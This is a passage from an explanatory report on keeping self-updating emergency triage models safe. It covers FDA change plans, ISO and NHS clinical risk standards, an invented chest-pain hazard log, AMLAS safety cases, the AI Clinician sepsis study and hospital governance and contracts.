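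An epidemic can require changes that a plan written in advance did not anticipate. The Perth general hospital's unchanged model deteriorated most during the state's first major wave of covid-19. A plan written in 2018 could have allowed retraining on new patients, but it could not have named covid-19 as an input. A general permission to add complaint codes might have helped, if the FDA had accepted it as specific enough. Without that permission, the manufacturer would have needed to submit a new application while the old model was failing.

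Relying on monitoring instead is harder in triage than in many other uses of medical AI. Software that reads an X-ray does not change whether the bone is broken, so later tests can show whether the reading was right. A triage score, however, can change the outcome that monitors would use to judge it. As the earlier examples showed, a useful model can appear to lose sensitivity, and a harmful update can look perfectly calibrated in a silent trial, so a regulator that watched only recorded outcomes could stop the useful model and approve the harmful update.

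For triage, the FDA's insistence that manufacturers describe changes in advance is easier to defend than it was as a general policy in 2019. Manufacturers have to commit to labels, tests and limits before the model can influence the evidence. Babic and colleagues are still right that a plan cannot foresee everything, but monitoring could fill more of that gap if it used outcomes the model had not affected. A regulator could ask for such outcomes as a condition of any plan with automatic updates, and US law already lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes made under a plan.

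## How manufacturers and hospitals argue that a changing system is safe

Manufacturers and hospitals work out whether a triage model is safe with a particular hospital's staff, patients and waiting times, which a regulator's authorisation does not settle. They do this through *clinical risk management*, which means finding the ways a system could harm patients and deciding what to do about each one. They often present the result as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Managing risks and making a safety case are both harder to do well when the model keeps changing after someone has signed the documents.

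### From hazard to accepted risk

ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing medical device risks, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A team identifies a hazard and its possible causes, then rates the severity and likelihood of the harm. It compares the risk with limits that senior managers have approved, adds controls where the risk is too high, and rates the remaining risk. Someone with authority then accepts the remaining risk or holds the product back. After launch, the team keeps checking that the controls work.

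NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reports that ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion document on machine learning, came out in June 2026. The final draft, which ISO put to a vote in February, covers both planned retraining and learning from each new patient (ISO, 2026). It advises manufacturers to set a model's acceptance criteria before testing, so that the results cannot influence them. It also recommends that the team include people who know the clinical workflow and what the data mean in practice. In triage, for example, such a person would know that a recorded "discharge" can mean the patient gave up waiting.

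Under the companion, manufacturers should define what triggers retraining, when to go back to an earlier version and how often to check for drift. NSF points out that the document rarely explains how to set the numbers, such as how much drift should cause concern. It also relies on developers being able to define the right answer for each patient, which is difficult when that answer is a level of urgency. The companion excludes large language models, so it would not cover a system like the one Wong tested in Hong Kong.

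### England's two standards

England has separate standards for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that use it (DCB0160). The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. The hospital does its own risk assessment and, under NHS guidance for adopters, checks that the manufacturer has met DCB0129. A triage model needs both assessments because they combine the manufacturer's knowledge of how the model learns with the hospital's knowledge of how long a level 3 patient waits.

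The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* says that DCB0160 covers any "new or modified" system. In a 2024 letter about electronic patient records, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, a minister wrote that the standards apply throughout a product's life, including version upgrades. A hospital could reassess a frozen version every month or two, but a model that changed every night would need either 365 assessments a year or one that covered every change it might make.

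The standards may soon change. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers, and all of them identified important gaps, including in AI governance. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

### A hazard log entry for chest pain

A *hazard log* is the working record of each hazard. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to track each hazard in the log from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. An invented example shows what an entry for a continuously learning model might need to cover.

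Suppose 90 patients a month arrive with chest pain and normal vital signs. If they wait, 10% need critical care, but if staff see them promptly, only 2% do. The model gives patients priority (level 2) if their predicted risk is 5% or more, and it retrains every month on the past two years of records. These patients waited before the hospital had the model, so the first version correctly predicts a 10% risk and gives them priority.

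Each month of good outcomes then replaces a month of older records and lowers the predicted risk by a third of a percentage point, which is too small a change to look alarming. The 16th update brings the prediction to 4.7%, and these patients go back to the ordinary queue.

Retraining takes a long time to undo this. For the next eight months, each new month of data replaces an older month in which these patients also waited, so the prediction stays at 4.7%. For nine months, these patients go into the ordinary queue, and about 65 more of them need critical care than if they had kept their priority.

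In the log entry below, severity and likelihood run from 1 to 5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives too low a priority to patients with chest pain |
| Cause | Prompt treatment prevents critical illness, and retraining treats the good outcomes as evidence of low risk |
| Effect | Late treatment of a heart attack, with lasting heart damage or death |
| Existing controls | Nurses can override the level; every patient with chest pain gets a heart tracing |
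| Initial rating | Severity 5, likelihood 4 |
| Added controls | No update may score these patients more than 2 percentage points below the launch version; emergency physicians review every update before release |
| Evidence | Levels from the launch version and the new version for the same 500 past patients with chest pain; clinicians' notes on every heart attack the model placed at levels 3 to 5 |
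| Remaining rating | Severity 5, likelihood 2 |
| Owner | A named emergency physician; the hospital's clinical safety officer accepts the remaining risk |
| Stop updates if | A new version moves more than 10 of the 500 patients to a less urgent level, or a patient with a heart attack gets a less urgent level than the launch version would have given |

Likelihood is the hardest field to fill in. A team that relied on incident reports from the first year would find few heart attacks with delayed care, because the tool was working then, and might rate the hazard as unlikely. The team should instead estimate what would happen if these patients lost their priority. The existing controls are weaker than they look, since a nurse may accept the model's triage level and a heart tracing can look normal during a heart attack.

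The test on 500 past patients doesn't need new outcomes, so the hospital can run it before each release. The other stopping condition requires the launch version to keep running in shadow mode. Stopping updates leaves the current version in use, so if patients have already lost their priority, the hospital also has to restore an earlier version.

### Safety cases and the York method

A safety case connects the separate risks in a hazard log in a single argument. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this model is safe for adult triage at this hospital", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method from the University of York for building such an argument for a machine learning component. The last column of the table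 applies the stages to triage.

| Stage | What the team does | Example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet, allowing for human checks | Patients with heart attacks must be seen quickly, even if a busy nurse accepts every recommendation |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Level 1 or 2 for 95% of heart attacks, including when a blood pressure reading is missing |
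| 3. Data | Sets standards for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and checks the data against them | Labels reflect urgency on arrival, before treatment changed the outcome |
| 4. Learning | Builds several models, records the reasons for each choice and selects one | Developers compare missed heart attacks as well as AUROC |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently on data hidden from its developers, looking for ways to make it fail | Testers include heart attacks in which the only symptom is breathlessness |
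| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the wider system and monitors the assumptions behind it | Staff check whether admission policy or complaint codes have changed |

A careful team would probably discover the chest pain problem in the third stage, when it asks whether the labels are accurate. To show how much labels matter, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels.

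AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe, requires the team to repeat its deployment stage for every later update. It is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of data before release, so it suits frozen versions much better than nightly learning. It also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of evidence. Many of these could be reused for the next monthly release, but someone would have to check which ones.

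### A test on sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician is a research model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. Like the triage models discussed here, it learned from recorded outcomes, specifically whether patients survived for 90 days. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to it.

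Clinical experts helped define four hazardous decisions, each of which gave too little or too much of one of the treatments. One was leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, and another was giving the maximum dose of vasopressors when blood pressure was already high. The researchers then compared the model's recommendations with what doctors had done at 984,269 points in past patients' treatment. The model made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the fourth could have been due to chance.

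Retraining the model with a penalty for hazardous decisions reduced the number it would have made from 20,079 to 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the 21,489 that doctors made.

The penalty is the most useful idea here for triage because it lets clinicians discourage a dangerous decision even when outcome records make it look harmless. Developers could penalise a triage model for giving level 4 to anyone with chest pain and low blood pressure, even if such patients had done well after prompt care.

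The evidence that the penalty made the AI Clinician safer is limited. The 12% figure comes from the data used for retraining and covers the same four decisions that the penalty targeted. Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether patients would have done better or test the model in a hospital. Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions may also have been right. For example, a doctor may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. The researchers retrained the model only once, so the study does not show whether the improvement would last through repeated updates.

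### When an update undermines the evidence

A safety case for a triage model might rest on a test in which the launch version caught 95% of heart attacks. After an update, that result describes a version the hospital no longer uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "living" safety case that changes with the system. Under this approach, developers compare each version with the previous one, date every piece of evidence, and link alert limits to the claims they support.

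Redoing all the evidence after every update would be impractical. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a process in which developers reopen the claims that a change has put in doubt. They prioritize the work by each claim's importance to safety and the cost of the new evidence. If an update changes only a triage model's weights, developers need new evidence for the claim about heart attacks but not for the claim that nurses can override the model.

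Other proposals use results from daily operation to raise or lower confidence in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) calculates how these results, including unfavourable ones, affect confidence in the whole argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, treats data from the road as the main source for improving the safety argument.

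This works less well in triage, because the tool affects patients' outcomes. In the chest pain example, about 22 (2%) of the 1,080 patients who get priority in the first year need critical care. A system that automatically updated the confidence in a safety claim would calculate a probability of almost 100% that the risk was below 5%, although the risk is 10% for patients who wait. Each claim therefore has to specify what care the patients received, and evidence that a group can safely wait has to come from patients who waited or from clinicians who have read the notes.

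Hospitals could also combine their evidence. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes ACR Assess-AI, a programme that monitors imaging software at several facilities. Clinical administrators can review cases when performance drops, and their findings feed back into the monitoring. Five similar emergency departments using the same triage model could find a rare fault about five times as fast as one alone. But if the model learned separately at each hospital, the five copies would soon differ, and evidence about one would apply less to the others.

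### Governance and contracts

The best-known recent US advice on how hospitals should manage AI is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI's partners include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance recommends that a hospital put a named person with suitable expertise in charge of AI, brief its board regularly, and check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. It is voluntary, as is a certification programme that the Joint Commission has since launched, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

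Under the guidance, hospitals should also report AI-related harm and near misses, including a serious drop in performance after an update. They should record these events in their usual incident systems and, where appropriate, share them confidentially with an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. For a self-updating triage model, a report would need the version number and the patient's score so that investigators could tell whether two missed heart attacks had the same cause.

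Contracts matter because the manufacturer usually controls the updates and much of the information about them. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to agree on who will monitor a tool and to set up a channel through which they learn about model changes that may require an extra check. They also suggest that data agreements cover the rights to model outputs and local performance data, and let the hospital audit the supplier's use of its data. A hospital that bought a continuously learning triage model would need more specific terms:

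- advance notice of each update, with the groups of patients whose triage levels would change, and the right to delay it
- every patient's score and the version that produced it
- the outcome labels used for training and the rules for assigning them
- continued access to an earlier version, and the right to switch the model off without the manufacturer's agreement

It is unclear how many hospitals test or monitor their models locally. The Joint Commission surveyed its accredited hospitals while preparing the guidance but included no figure in it. It warns there that AI tools may not get consistent outside review, especially in the hospitals where they are used. In England, the focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after launch and considered current compliance checks inadequate.

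### The risk of paperwork

A hospital could have a complete hazard log and safety case and still be unsafe. The log's chest pain entry would look just as thorough if nobody had run the test on 500 past patients. NSF warns that a manufacturer can cite the new ISO guidance at every clause and still have a risk file that would fail serious scrutiny. Frequent updates make this more likely, because staff who must renew the same documents every month may start copying the previous month's answers.

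The English focus groups still wanted clinical risk management to be mandatory because they thought voluntary compliance would not protect patients well enough. Having someone try to disprove the claims in the safety documents is a better response to the paperwork problem than dropping the documents. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes how Hawkins and Ryan Conmy examine a safety case through argument and counterargument to decide what needs monitoring. In triage, a clinician from outside the project could look for cases that contradict the claim that patients with chest pain can safely be assigned to level 3, starting with patients who left without being seen.

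A hospital can also test its update process. If two years of monthly updates have passed without delay, the model may be very good or the stopping conditions may be too loose. Engineers could submit a version designed to place some heart attacks at level 4, keep it disconnected from live patients, and see whether anyone stops it.
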